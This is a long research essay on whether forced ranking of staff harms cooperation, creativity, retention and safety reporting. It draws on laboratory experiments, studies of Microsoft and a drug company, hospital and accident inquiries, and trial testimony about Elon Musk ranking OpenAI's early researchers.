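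Berger points out that harming a colleague without getting caught is usually much harder in a real office, so the size of this loss is a poor guide to what would happen there. The direction of the effect is more informative, because it matches the tournament experiments that found more sabotage when the prize gap was wider. Engel and Simon also compared four levels of competition and found that both effort and sabotage rose as competition intensified. Even without a quota, those of Berger's supervisors who chose to spread their grades widely tended to see more sabotage in the next round. Honest grading therefore carries some of the same risk where people can easily hurt one another.

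Loberg and colleagues looked for subtler damage from forced ranking. They ran three experiments, each with 20 supervisors and 60 employees from a German university who worked together for ten rounds. In the second experiment, which used cards like the first, the three employees in each group worked together to sort three piles, one after another. In the third, they estimated figures such as the population of Brazil.

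| Task | Measure | Supervisor free to divide the bonus | Forced division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cards alone | Seconds for one pile | 314 | 274 |
| Sorting cards as a team | Seconds for three piles | 395 | 472 |
| Estimating figures together | Average error | 8.1% | 20.6% |
| Estimating figures together | Relevant messages per person per round | 8.2 | 5.2 |

The same rule made individuals about 13% quicker but teams about 19% slower. Sabotage is very unlikely to explain the slowdown, because teammates sat face to face and the supervisor was watching. However, card sorting is an odd example of teamwork, since people who each had their own pile took less time than a team did.

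The estimating task is closer to research because nobody could do it alone. Everyone knew Germany's population and how it compared with that of the United States. One employee also knew how many more people Brazil had than Egypt, another how Egypt compared with Spain, and the third how Germany compared with Spain. To work out the answer, they had to combine these facts in a chatroom that the supervisor couldn't see. Under the forced split, one would get €40, another €20 and the third nothing. An employee who collected the others' facts but didn't share her own would be the only one with the right answer.

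In both conditions, the employees shared a fixed €60, so only the supervisor gained from better estimates. When the supervisor was free to pay them equally, and usually did, they still helped each other. The forced split cut the number of relevant messages, which held information their colleagues needed, by more than a third. Small talk fell by less, and that drop may have been due to chance.

The employees also thought the forced split was less fair in both of the joint tasks. Their average rating of how fairly the supervisor had rewarded them fell from 4.04 to 3.22 on a scale from 1 to 5. There was no clear difference when people had sorted cards alone. This fits the theory Loberg and colleagues were testing, that people consider unequal rewards fair for separate work and equal rewards fair for joint work. The experiment used a harsh version of forced ranking, in which one person out of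 three got no bonus. Loberg and colleagues expect smaller differences in pay to have smaller effects, both good and bad.

Cardella and colleagues studied how people treat each other after a ranking has decided who stays. Those who remained played four games for money. In one, a player decided how much of $12 to share with a partner. In another, players chose how much to put into a common account. In a third, one player sent money to a partner, who received triple the amount and decided how much to return. In the last, a player could take money from a partner. Compared with the top-scoring half of the baseline group, the survivors of the ranking shared less, contributed less, sent less, returned less and took more.

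Survivors of the ranking have seen half the group leave and have also beaten them, and either experience could make them less generous. To separate the two effects, Cardella and colleagues removed half the students in a third group at random. Those who remained had seen the same number of people leave but had not won their places. They behaved more like the baseline group than like the survivors of the ranking, so the competition seems to have reduced generosity more than the departures did. If this held at a company, dismissing people by rank would hurt cooperation more than closing a whole project and losing the same number of staff.

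The random group is also an imperfect comparison, because its survivors included slow typists, whereas everyone who survived the ranking was fast, and fast typists might be less generous to begin with. Comparing the ranking's survivors with the top half of the baseline group largely avoids this problem, because those students were fast too. Miller's summary of this experiment and a second one in the paper is that competitive firing can raise individual output in the short term, but appears to leave the survivors less cooperative and more willing to undercut each other.

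Two other experiments help to explain why. In Ghana, Grosch et al. (2022) found that competition reduced cooperation when winners earned much more than losers, mainly among the winners. A comparison with random payments led them to suspect that rivalry was part of the reason. *The hidden cost of downsizing* (LSE Business Review, 2017) describes an experiment in which an employer had a financial reason to lay off a worker. When the employer chose to do so, the remaining workers reduced their effort substantially. Cardella's students typed faster before the cut, when they could still save themselves, while the workers in the layoff experiment slowed down after it. A company that dismisses people every year would have both effects at once, and neither experiment lasted long enough to show which is larger.

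### Creative work and time to explore

Counting sevens and typing ISBNs have right answers that a supervisor can check quickly. In *Forced Rating Systems from Employee and Supervisor Perspectives*, Cardinaels and Feichter (2021) gave employees a creative task and had supervisors judge the results. They found no difference between forced and free ratings in effort or creative performance. The result doesn't prove there was no difference, but a gain about as large as Cardella's 21.5% would be hard to reconcile with it.

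Forced ratings made the employees more stressed, as shown by questionnaires and biological measurements. Extra effort increased creativity less among people under more stress. Ranked employees could therefore be trying just as hard as the others but producing less creative work.

The forced system also made the ratings worse. They depended less on an employee's actual creativity and more on eloquent writing and attempts to game the system. Cardinaels and Feichter confirmed in a further online experiment that forced ratings work differently when supervisors have to judge quality themselves than when they have an objective measure. A supervisor who must give different ratings to three ideas of similar quality has to find some difference between them, and the easiest one to see may be how well each employee writes.

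Schleicher, Bull and Green (2009) asked people to rate others under both a forced distribution and a traditional system. According to Berger's summary, the raters found decisions harder and less fair under the forced distribution. In Berger's own experiment, supervisors also found grading harder after the quota was introduced. Workers who had experienced free grading first thought their supervisor had been fairer and better able to give suitable grades before the change.

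Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016) compared two errors in the laboratory and found that failing to reward someone who deserved it reduced effort significantly more than rewarding someone who didn't. Generous managers mostly make the second, less harmful error. When a team is strong, a quota forces its manager to leave some deserving people unrewarded.

The experiment most relevant to Altman's point about long periods of time is one that Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso published in 2013 to test Manso's theory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could make small changes to a strategy they knew worked, or try selling in a new place, which would probably lose them money at first. Some earned a fixed wage, some earned a share of the profits from all 20 rounds, and others earned a share of the profits from the last ten rounds only. Early losses didn't reduce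 the last group's pay, and that group explored more and was more likely to find the best strategy.

Ederer and Manso also told some participants that poor profits in the first half would end their job. The threat made them less innovative, though a payment on dismissal reduced the effect. This supports Altman's complaint that researchers must constantly show results. However, the participants had to reach a profit target rather than compete with each other, so the experiment is evidence against dismissing people quickly for poor results, not against ranking them. The problem could arise at a company that never ranks its researchers, and ranking them only every three years could avoid it.

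### How far this carries to AI researchers

A researcher at a frontier AI company earns far more than these students, chose her employer, may work with the same people for years and often cares about what the company is trying to do. Some of these differences could make forced ranking affect her more than it affected the students, and others could make it affect her less.

Forced ranking would probably raise output less at AI companies than it did in Berger's experiment. It worked on his students partly because the job was dull and the supervisors rewarded almost everyone. People who believe they are working on one of the most important technologies in history are usually motivated without a €10 bonus. Berger also found that forced grades helped the weaker groups most. By his estimates, the gain shrinks as a group's score on an initial test rises, and it would disappear at about 65 points.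 The average group scored 49. Counting and research require different skills, but companies that hire very selectively have reason to doubt that they would see a 12% improvement.

Researchers' pay could make ranking matter less or more. A wealthy researcher may not care about a smaller bonus, in which case the effects found in the laboratory would be weaker at an AI company. Or she may take the low grade as an insult and accept a competitor's offer. Laboratory participants can't leave for a competitor, so these experiments can't show whether ranking drives good people away or attracts them.

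People who dislike being ranked can avoid companies that have always ranked their staff, so resentment is less likely there than at a company that introduces ranking later. By Altman's account, Musk had the ranking done at a laboratory whose researchers were already in their jobs. Berger's groups that switched to forced grades are therefore a better comparison than those that had them from the start. The groups that switched had a brief gain and then a loss. But each round lasted two and a half minutes, so the results can't be used to predict how long a team of researchers would stay discouraged.

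Working together for years should restrain even quiet sabotage, because someone who never answers questions eventually gets a reputation for it. But the teams in Loberg's experiments stayed together for all ten rounds, and the damage was much the same at the end as at the beginning. Loberg and colleagues think the longer intervals and larger rewards in real jobs might strengthen both the good and the bad effects. Their teams had only three members, though, and people gain less from harming a colleague in a large pool.

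Commitment to a mission is the hardest difference to judge. A researcher who wants a safety project to succeed may help a rival with it even if this lowers her own grade. The students in the estimating task also had some goodwill, since they helped each other without payment when their supervisor could pay them equally. The forced split reduced that help but did not end it. Goodwill towards strangers in a chatroom is a poor proxy for a conviction that has shaped somebody's career, so forced ranking may well reduce helping less among AI researchers.

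The few studies of people other than students give mixed guidance. *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* reports that students and full-time employees reacted differently to ranking, so exact figures for one group should not be assumed to apply to the other. Pull and Glökler (2020) concluded from a field study in Germany that forced distribution might make employees less cooperative, as it did in the laboratory. Researchers writing in The Conversation (*Is job insecurity really the great motivator some managers believe it is*) drew on more than a hundred studies and judged Jack Welch both right and wrong about the threat of dismissal. People did perform better when their jobs were extremely insecure.

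The loss of cooperation is the result most likely to hold at an AI company. It appeared in several countries, when people sorted cards, pooled facts and divided money, and it fits tournament theory. The finding that ranking brought no gain in creative work rests mainly on one experiment, but it is relevant because few people would call frontier research routine. Ranking might speed up the routine parts that a manager can count, such as cleaning data or fixing well-defined bugs, if the engineers doing them don't need much help from each other.

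None of these experiments measured safety reporting. The estimating task came closest. In it, people under a forced ranking told their colleagues less of what they knew. But telling a colleague a useful fact is different from telling a manager that a model is dangerous. A safety report may delay a launch and embarrass a friend, and a ranked employee might make one because it would embarrass a rival.

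An experiment on this would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant a serious fault in a team's shared work, let one member find it shortly before a deadline, and make the team's bonus depend on finishing in time. They could then compare how often people report the fault when their supervisor must rank them and when ranking is optional. In half the teams, the fault could be the finder's own, to test whether ranking makes people slower to admit mistakes.

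## Field studies from other employers: ranking, patience and accidents

Field studies let researchers examine whether employees resign, spend years on one idea or put people in danger, which the students in the laboratory experiments couldn't do. But employers rarely choose at random whom to rank, so confounders are a problem again.

### Microsoft's ranking system

Critics of ranking often point to Microsoft, which ranked its staff from the 1990s until 2013. Orosz, who worked there from 2012, writes that the company did not advertise the system to employees until the mid-2000s. In 2004 an anonymous employee who blogged as Mini Microsoft described the ranking meetings, having heard about them from a new manager. Managers sorted a team into columns of high, medium and low performers on a whiteboard, then argued about the order within each column. To set the mood, they asked whom they would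 put in the lifeboat if the team were on a sinking boat. The new manager's advice for doing better in these meetings was to become more visible.

In 2012 Kurt Eichenwald wrote in Vanity Fair that every current and former Microsoft employee he had interviewed called ranking the most destructive process in the company. A former software developer told him that people on a team of ten knew from the first day that two would get a great review, seven a mediocre one and one a terrible one, however good they all were, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Stack Ranking*. Many of the best developers avoided working with each other for that reason, according to Eichenwald's article, quoted in BGR's *Fear And Loathing In Redmond*. Stephen Toulouse, who had just left Microsoft after 18 years, told GeekWire it was "incredibly demoralizing" to hear that you had worked 80-hour weeks and exceeded your goals, but so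 had somebody else in your group.

People who agree to talk to a journalist about a company's "lost decade" are not a random sample of its staff. A fixed curve also guarantees that most employees miss the top grade. Someone in human resources told Orosz that everyone graded from 2 to 5 was disappointed, while those who got a 1 thought they deserved it. Still, these accounts describe behaviour as well as hurt feelings. They report that strong developers avoided each other, as one would expect when small teams have to meet quotas.

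It is harder to tell which of Microsoft's troubles came from ranking. In 2013 Orosz's team was building a web version of Skype, and asked the team behind Microsoft's new browser to include a plug-in that would let people make calls without installing anything. After weeks of discussion, the browser team refused because its target was to keep the download small. The story supports Orosz's point that Microsoft's divisions didn't cooperate, but a team with a narrow target would have the same reason to refuse even if nobody ranked its members.

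Microsoft's head of human resources, Lisa Brummel, ended stack ranking in an email to staff on 12 November 2013 (Miller, 2013, *'Stack Ranking' Ends at Microsoft, Generating Heated Debate*). The email, which GeekWire printed, abolished the curve and the grades and let managers divide a fixed budget for bonuses and raises as they saw fit. Reviews would now cover how employees used other people's ideas and helped others succeed, as well as their own work. Managers gave Brummel a standing ovation when she announced the change. She told GeekWire that a forced distribution didn't encourage the teamwork the company wanted from its One Microsoft reorganisation.

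Satya Nadella became chief executive three months later, and Microsoft has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Nobody can say how much of that growth would have happened if Microsoft had kept ranking, because there is no company that kept the curve but was otherwise the same to compare it with. Microsoft changed a great deal else at about the same time, including its structure, its chief executive and, with the purchase of Nokia's phone business, its range of products. It was also already selling some of the products behind its later growth while the curve was in force, including its cloud service, Azure, from 2010 and Office by subscription from 2011. Nadella himself rose through the company under the curve. Bond (2025), in *Cut to the Curve*, lists Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, among the large companies that kept some form of forced ranking.

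The same problem weakens the claim that ranking caused the decline before 2013. Hacking Distributed's *Stack Ranking is Not the Cause of Microsoft's Troubles* (2013) argues that Microsoft prospered for years with ranking in place, and that it fell behind because its leaders missed the internet, mobile phones, social networks and the cloud. This makes it hard to believe that ranking alone ruins a company, but it doesn't rule out that ranking contributed. A company might miss a new market because the people who saw it coming had left, or had learned not to risk a bad year. The list of failures also soon became outdated, since the cloud became one of Microsoft's great successes.

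Microsoft later became stricter. In 2023, Orosz writes, it began asking managers to rate each employee's impact without telling the employee, and used these ratings to set bonuses and raises. In early 2025, it dismissed people for poor performance after managers had spent months evaluating staff, including some at the most senior levels. Orosz quotes a termination letter, first reported by Business Insider, that took effect immediately. Some of those dismissed got no severance pay, and Microsoft seems to have skipped the improvement plan that large technology companies usually offer first. None of this reporting mentions a quota, so Microsoft appears to have made these dismissals without forced ranking.

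### Who leaves when a company ranks

Bond's study offers much better evidence than Microsoft's history, because it compares people inside one company. Bond followed all 6,740 employees of a multinational drug company through its performance review for 2016. The company paid above the market rate. It did not strictly enforce the lower grades, so its ranking was much gentler than GE's. It tried to limit the top two grades to 20% of staff, but managers nominated about 26%. Executives then moved 251 of the 1,774 nominees down to "Solid", the grade most of the company received.

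This comes close to a natural experiment. The nominees who lost their top grade and those who kept it had earned similar grades the year before. Executives far above them usually made the cuts, and they downgraded more people on teams with several nominees so that each manager would keep at least one. Over the next 18 months, 16% of the downgraded employees resigned, compared with 10% of those who kept their top grade. If both groups had left at the lower rate, the company would have kept about 15 more people. That is a small share of a workforce of 6,740, but their managers had rated them among the best.

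At the drug company, people who had narrowly missed the top grade left almost as often as the lowest performers, whereas David Calhoun expected ranking to make the bottom third leave. A fall in retention is therefore harder to read as a sign that ranking is working.

Extra bonus money did not solve the problem. Managers moved bonus money from top-graded employees to the downgraded, who received about $40,500 on average, compared with $29,400 for those who kept their grade. They also told the downgraded that the grade would not hurt their prospects. This was largely true, since both groups were equally likely to win a top grade the following year. One finance executive described an employee, "Chris", who got the same bonus as a top-graded colleague but was still furious. "I've never been solid at anything in my whole life", Chris said in February, and he left at the end of April.

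Tournament theory would not have predicted Chris's reaction, because he lost no money. Many people at frontier AI companies have been top performers since school and get frequent offers from competitors, so they may be especially likely to react as he did.

Bond's estimates are uncertain, however. Without adjustment, the downgraded employees left at a rate about a third higher than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjustment for tenure, age, team and other factors, their rate was about double that of the others. Executives did not choose whom to downgrade at random, and may occasionally have picked people they expected to leave. The year after the review, 5% of the downgraded were promoted, compared with 10% of the top-graded. That gap was no longer statistically clear once Bond adjusted for other factors, but an ambitious employee who noticed it might reasonably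 have started looking for another job. Bond also did not measure whether scarce top grades made everyone else work harder, so the study estimates one harm of ranking but not its benefits.

Ranking may also affect men and women differently. Yan, Li and colleagues studied this in *Forced Ranking Systems and Gender Gaps in Job Tenure* (Management Science). In career histories from online profiles, they found that women stayed in their jobs for less time than men on average, and that the gap narrowed when employers abandoned forced ranking. In an experiment, women under forced ranking left their roles sooner and more often than men, even when both competed on equal terms. They also found in a survey that more women than men resigned under forced ranking.

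Each method makes up for a weakness in another. An employer that drops ranking may also improve parental leave in the same year, which could narrow the gap by itself. The experiment avoids that problem, but leaving an experimental role is a much smaller step than leaving a career. Together, the methods make a fairly good case that ranking contributes to the gap. They do not show that ending ranking makes people stay longer overall, because the gap would also narrow if men left sooner. At an AI company, a healthy average retention rate could hide a group that is leaving much faster than the rest.

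### Scientists with time to fail

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) is the closest field test of Altman's point about long periods of time. It compares biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American research charity, with similar biologists who relied on grants from the US government's National Institutes of Health. The comparison tests Manso's prediction that tolerating early failure encourages innovation.

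The Hughes institute funds people and lets them change direction. It appoints scientists for five years at a time, is lenient at their first review, and gives those it doesn't renew some money to wind down their work. A typical government grant runs for three to five years and pays for a project the scientist has described in advance. A scientist whose project fails will struggle to get the grant renewed.

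The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks scientists who are already doing unusually well, so a simple comparison with other scientists would not show the effect of an appointment. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes appointees with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate how likely the institute was to choose them, and gave more weight to the unappointed scientists who were likelier choices. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

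Suppose the appointed scientists went from two highly cited papers each to six, while the weighted comparison group went from two to four. The method would attribute two of the four extra papers to the institute, since the scientists would probably have written the other two anyway as they gained experience.

The appointees published about 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published about 35% more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers cited less than the same scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. Flops therefore increased roughly in line with total output, while top 1% papers increased more than twice as much. The appointees also moved into new subjects more often, which suggests that they were exploring and not just working harder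 on what they already knew.

Matching can only account for what is on record. The institute's judges talk to candidates and read their plans, so they may recognise a scientist who is about to make a discovery before any of it is published. If they are good at this, some of the extra success would have happened without the appointment. Appointees may also have more money to spend, which would help even under rules that demanded quick results. Prestige could also matter, because scientists may cite a paper more readily when its author holds a famous appointment. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang tested this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014) by tracking citations to papers that appointees had published before they were chosen. They found only a small, brief increase, so prestige probably explains little of the result.

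This is good evidence for patience, and Altman's remark about time fits it well. Like the lemonade-stand experiment, it is much weaker evidence about ranking. Scientists in both groups had to win fierce competitions for their money, and the Hughes institute does eventually drop people, though it first gives them several years in which a failure won't end their funding.

Even the "impatient" grants in this comparison last at least three years, much longer than the time between annual reviews. But biology is often slower than AI research, since an experiment on mice may take a year or more. The results therefore apply best to an AI company's slowest projects.

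### Why better-led teams can report more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard, compared eight nursing units in two hospitals. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reports that units whose nurses rated their manager and teamwork highly had higher recorded rates of medication errors. Edmondson had expected better-led units to have fewer errors.

Edmondson suspected that the good units talked about their mistakes more, rather than making more of them. She sent a colleague to observe the units and interview their staff, without telling him the units' error rates or survey results. He ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates. Nurses in the open units treated mistakes as normal and worth recording, while those in the closed units expected blame.

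The number of reported errors equals the number made multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose one hospital unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 30 and reports 20%. The first reports 16 errors and the second reports six. A director who rewarded low figures would reward the more dangerous unit and teach nurses in the other to keep quiet about errors.

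Edmondson studied only eight units and could not count mistakes that nobody noticed or admitted, so the better-led units may really have made more errors. But her explanation has changed how researchers read incident counts, and it applies directly to AI companies. A company that publishes many flaws in its own models may have worse models or more honest staff, and the count alone doesn't show which.

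In a later study, *Disrupted Routines* (2001), Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano followed 16 hospitals that were adopting a less invasive method of heart surgery. The operation required nurses and technicians to speak up to surgeons in ways they never had. Hospitals that succeeded had used practice sessions and early trials to make people comfortable doing so. However, the researchers measured success by whether the team mastered and kept using the method, not by how many patients survived. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, notes that research on psychologically safe and diverse teams more often measures productivity and profit than safety.

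Research on safety climate comes closer to measuring harm. Safety climate is how much priority employees say their employer gives to safety, usually in a questionnaire. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of −0.2 to −0.3 between safety climate and injuries, so workplaces with a better climate had somewhat fewer injuries. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries. The most reliable predictor was whether employees believed management was committed to safety, which gives some support to the view that leaders matter.

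Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted the later safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. Staff who have just seen a colleague hurt will naturally think worse of their employer's attitude to safety. A survey that finds a poor climate after an accident therefore can't show that the climate caused the accident.

The link also looks stronger when employees report both safety climate and safety performance. In an earlier meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (2006), Clarke found that safety climate had a correlation of about −0.2 with accidents, but of more than 0.4 with how far employees followed safety rules and took part in safety work. Researchers usually measure that behaviour by asking the same employees who rate the climate, and those who feel good about the company may answer both questionnaires favourably.

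Company records can understate injuries, especially at employers with a poor safety climate. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the same workers. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left about 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, while those with a good climate had left out about 47%. A researcher who relied on the logs would therefore underestimate how much climate matters. The medical claims independently confirm Edmondson's finding.

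Even accurate injury rates may not help much in predicting rare disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The company's review panel, led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were under control. Preventing falls and burns takes different habits from preventing an explosion. A dangerous model release is more like the explosion, so correlations from workplace injuries are at best a loose guide to it.

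### What accident inquiries found

Surveys can show that two things are correlated, but not how a warning passed from the engineer who raised it to the executive who ignored it. Accident investigators can trace that path because they have the emails and can question everyone involved.

The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off during the launch and struck the left wing. NASA engineers could not tell from the film how bad the damage was, so they tried three times to get better pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers asked who had a formal requirement for the images, found nobody and did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

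The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its 2003 report that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the flight was unsafe, rather than that it was safe. The engineers could not do this without the pictures they had been refused. One engineer wrote a strongly worded email about the refusal but never sent it. He told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

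Several people openly raised the engineers' concern, but managers with the power to act did nothing. One man also never sent the email that contained his strongest words. He might have sent it if he had felt psychologically safe, but that would not have made anyone order the pictures.

At Boeing, the pressure came from the market. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a new flight-control system pushed their noses down. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around that system. The company argued to regulators that the system's record in a military tanker was enough evidence, although it worked differently in the MAX and Boeing did not tell pilots about important differences. A 2020 report on the crashes by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cited a 2016 Boeing survey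 of employees who checked aircraft on the regulator's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

This survey is valuable because Boeing did it before the crashes, when nobody could have adjusted their answers to fit the outcome. But there is no matching figure for Airbus, or for Boeing in a decade when its new aircraft didn't crash, so it is hard to know whether 39% is unusually high.

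Nearly every inquiry has this problem, since investigators usually study organisations that failed. Suppose that ten companies have accidents and 100 similar companies do not, and investigators find schedule pressure at nine of the ten. Their reports would be the same however many of the other 100 were under pressure, but the importance of pressure depends on that number. If it were 85, about 10% of the pressured companies would have had an accident, compared with 6% of the rest, and pressure would matter only a little. If it were 20, the figures would be 31% and 1%, and pressure would matter far more.

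Hindsight adds to this. After the shuttle broke up, the email about the wing stood out from thousands of others about problems that did no harm, but managers could not have acted on every warning and still launched.

The Columbia board did better than most by also studying organisations with good records, including the US Navy's submarine programme. Kroll and colleagues discuss the same programme, SUBSAFE, which the navy set up to guarantee that hulls stay watertight. They report that the navy has since lost one submarine, the USS Scorpion, after cutting safety work from its overhaul to return it to sea sooner. Experts still dispute why the Scorpion sank, and submarines and space shuttles differ in so many ways that the navy's better record can't be attributed to culture alone.

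Inquiries are therefore good at showing how a warning got lost, but not how often the same habits do no harm. There are too few AI companies for statistics to settle much, so knowing how warnings get lost may be more useful for them.

### Who can stop a launch

Kroll and colleagues draw on this history to argue that a good culture reduces risk only where staff have the authority to act. They describe culture as a "permitting frame" that makes it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision stands only if the airline has already agreed to accept the consequences. Their main example is Challenger, the space shuttle that exploded in 1986. A few engineers warned repeatedly that the weather would be too cold for the rockets, and their colleagues heard them, but the launch went ahead.

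Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical of companies that appoint an official critic. In experiments that asked one member of a team to play devil's advocate, the criticism had little effect when the others knew it was a role. A safety team at an AI company could have similarly little effect if it attends every meeting but cannot delay anything. They think such a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Without these, the company appears to be scrutinised but its risks stay the same.

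Large technology companies already give some of their engineers this kind of power, though for a different purpose. Site reliability engineers keep online services running, and many of them work with an "error budget". If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the budget is about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, new features have to wait. Executives can usually overrule this, but the engineers' culture deliberately makes it difficult, and an override requires a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues argue that the system works because leaders commit to the limit in advance, before anyone has a launch to defend.

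An AI company could do the same with a dangerous capability. It could agree in advance not to release any model that helps users break into computers more often than a set rate, whatever the launch date. An engineer who found the problem just before launch would then only have to show that the model exceeded the limit, without also having to persuade an impatient executive that there should be one.

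The argument has limits, which Kroll and colleagues partly acknowledge. Most of their cases are disasters, so their evidence has the same selection problem as the inquiries, and they don't measure how much authority reduces risk. People may also not use the formal power they have. An engineer who can stop a launch but expects a low grade for doing so might decide that a worrying result is probably a false alarm, which is one reason not to rank the people who hold that power.

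The reliability example is also an easy case, because an outage drives away the company's own customers. Much of the harm from an unsafe model could fall on people who never used it. Kroll and colleagues think that when safety conflicts with a company's interests in this way, the commitment has to come from outside, chiefly from regulation. They do see one source of pressure within the industry, because companies compete fiercely for leading AI developers, who can and do change employers when they think a company isn't serious about safety.

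## Sworn testimony about OpenAI's leaders

A trial has some of the strengths of an accident inquiry. Witnesses answer questions under oath, and both sides can use old emails that their writers never expected a court to read. But lawyers ask questions to win a case, and nobody has the job of finding out what went wrong. *Musk v. Altman* opened in federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Over three weeks, the jury heard from most of the people who had run OpenAI, including Elon Musk, who was suing, and two of the defendants, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

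### The list and the layoffs

On 5 May, Brockman gave the most specific account of the ranking. He testified that Musk demanded a list of OpenAI's people and their contributions, and that the company then laid off five to ten of them at Musk's insistence. He called the effect on morale "significantly negative" and said the layoffs made recruiting harder, according to The Verge's live blog from the courtroom, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026).

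Altman gave a harsher account a week later. He said Musk made Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who later became chief scientist, rank the researchers before cutting some of them, and that the "huge damage" lasted "for a long time", according to JBizNews' *Elon Musk Did ‘Huge Damage’ To OpenAI Culture By Ranking Engineers*. In a CNN report carried by KION, he said the ranking had "demotivated" some key researchers, who were presumably not at risk of being cut. If Altman is right, the ranking hurt some of the staff it was supposed to keep, much as the drug company in Bond's study lost people its managers had rated among the best.

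The two accounts agree on the main points, but Brockman described a list of contributions and Altman described a ranking. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million but was rarely there. Joshua Achiam, who joined in 2017 and is now the company's chief futurist, said that seeing Musk in the office was like seeing Bigfoot. A donor who isn't there to see the work might reasonably ask others for a list of who is doing it well, but the list became a ranking when somebody used it to decide who should go.

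Neither man's reported testimony gives a date for the layoffs, which must have happened between OpenAI's launch in December 2015 and Musk's departure from its board in February 2018. Achiam put the staff at about 50 when he joined. Cutting five to ten of 50 people would be a 10% to 20% reduction, at least as large as one of GE's annual rounds. OpenAI's tax return for 2017 lists 99 employees, probably because such returns count everyone who worked there during the year. The cut would be 5% to 10% of that number. Either way, most people at OpenAI would have known someone who lost their job.

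Achiam was a friendly witness for OpenAI, but his account is hard to reconcile with lasting damage. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that he described the OpenAI of 2017 as an extension of a university laboratory, without a "publish or perish" culture. If the layoffs came before he arrived, the culture had recovered enough for a newcomer to admire it. If they came later, OpenAI had a patient research culture for much of Musk's time there. The claim that the damage lasted a long time therefore rests mainly on Altman's word, although Achiam's account doesn't rule out harm, since an intern might not have noticed what older colleagues had stopped telling each other.

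### What the founders wrote at the time

Some emails from Musk's years at OpenAI support Altman's description of him as impatient. In a February 2016 exchange included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told his co-founders that the laboratory should achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people elsewhere would take notice. He wanted this result from the laboratory as a whole and said it needn't be a huge breakthrough. Sutskever replied that the staff could manage a conventionally significant result in that time, but that a result that changed the field would be "harder, riskier, and take longer". The exchange doesn't show that Musk threatened researchers who were slow.

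The same emails show that OpenAI would have had performance reviews even without Musk. In June 2015 Altman proposed that researchers' financial gains should not depend on what they built, and Musk agreed. But in February 2016 Brockman wrote that new researchers would get a salary of $175,000 and a yearly bonus of $125,000, which a performance review could reduce to nothing or raise well above the full amount. Brockman was therefore willing to judge researchers and pay them accordingly, and his complaint at the trial was about dismissals.

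The published evidence does not seem to include the ranking of researchers or an order to draw one up. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes dozens of emails and texts from Musk's time at OpenAI, most of them about money, control and the fear of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and appears to mention neither. The two men were recalling events from at least eight years earlier, apparently without a document to check their memories against.

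The surviving messages give a mixed picture of how the founders felt about Musk. Around the time of OpenAI's founding, Sutskever texted Brockman that Musk might spend half a day a week with them, and worried that the workplace could "become very stressful". On New Year's Day 2018, Sutskever wrote to Musk, calling him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world" and thanking him for pushing OpenAI to build custom hardware. Brockman wrote to Musk the same day that it was an honour to work with him. Musk had stopped his quarterly donations by then, so both men had a reason to flatter him.

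Brockman and Sutskever also seem to have reacted differently when Musk left. Brockman testified that his main feeling was "relief", according to Piedmont Exedra. But Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, texted him at the time that Sutskever had been "visibly devastated". Altman called the departure a morale boost "in some ways" but also said it affected OpenAI "up and down". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that people worried about funding and wondered whether Musk would take revenge.

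Morale and recruiting could have suffered for several reasons besides the layoffs. In June 2017 Musk hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, for Tesla, and wrote that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". He held back his $5 million quarterly donation that August. In October he told a colleague at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, to feel free to hire from OpenAI. Brockman also testified that he and three others had spent several months working on Tesla's self-driving software because they felt unable to refuse.

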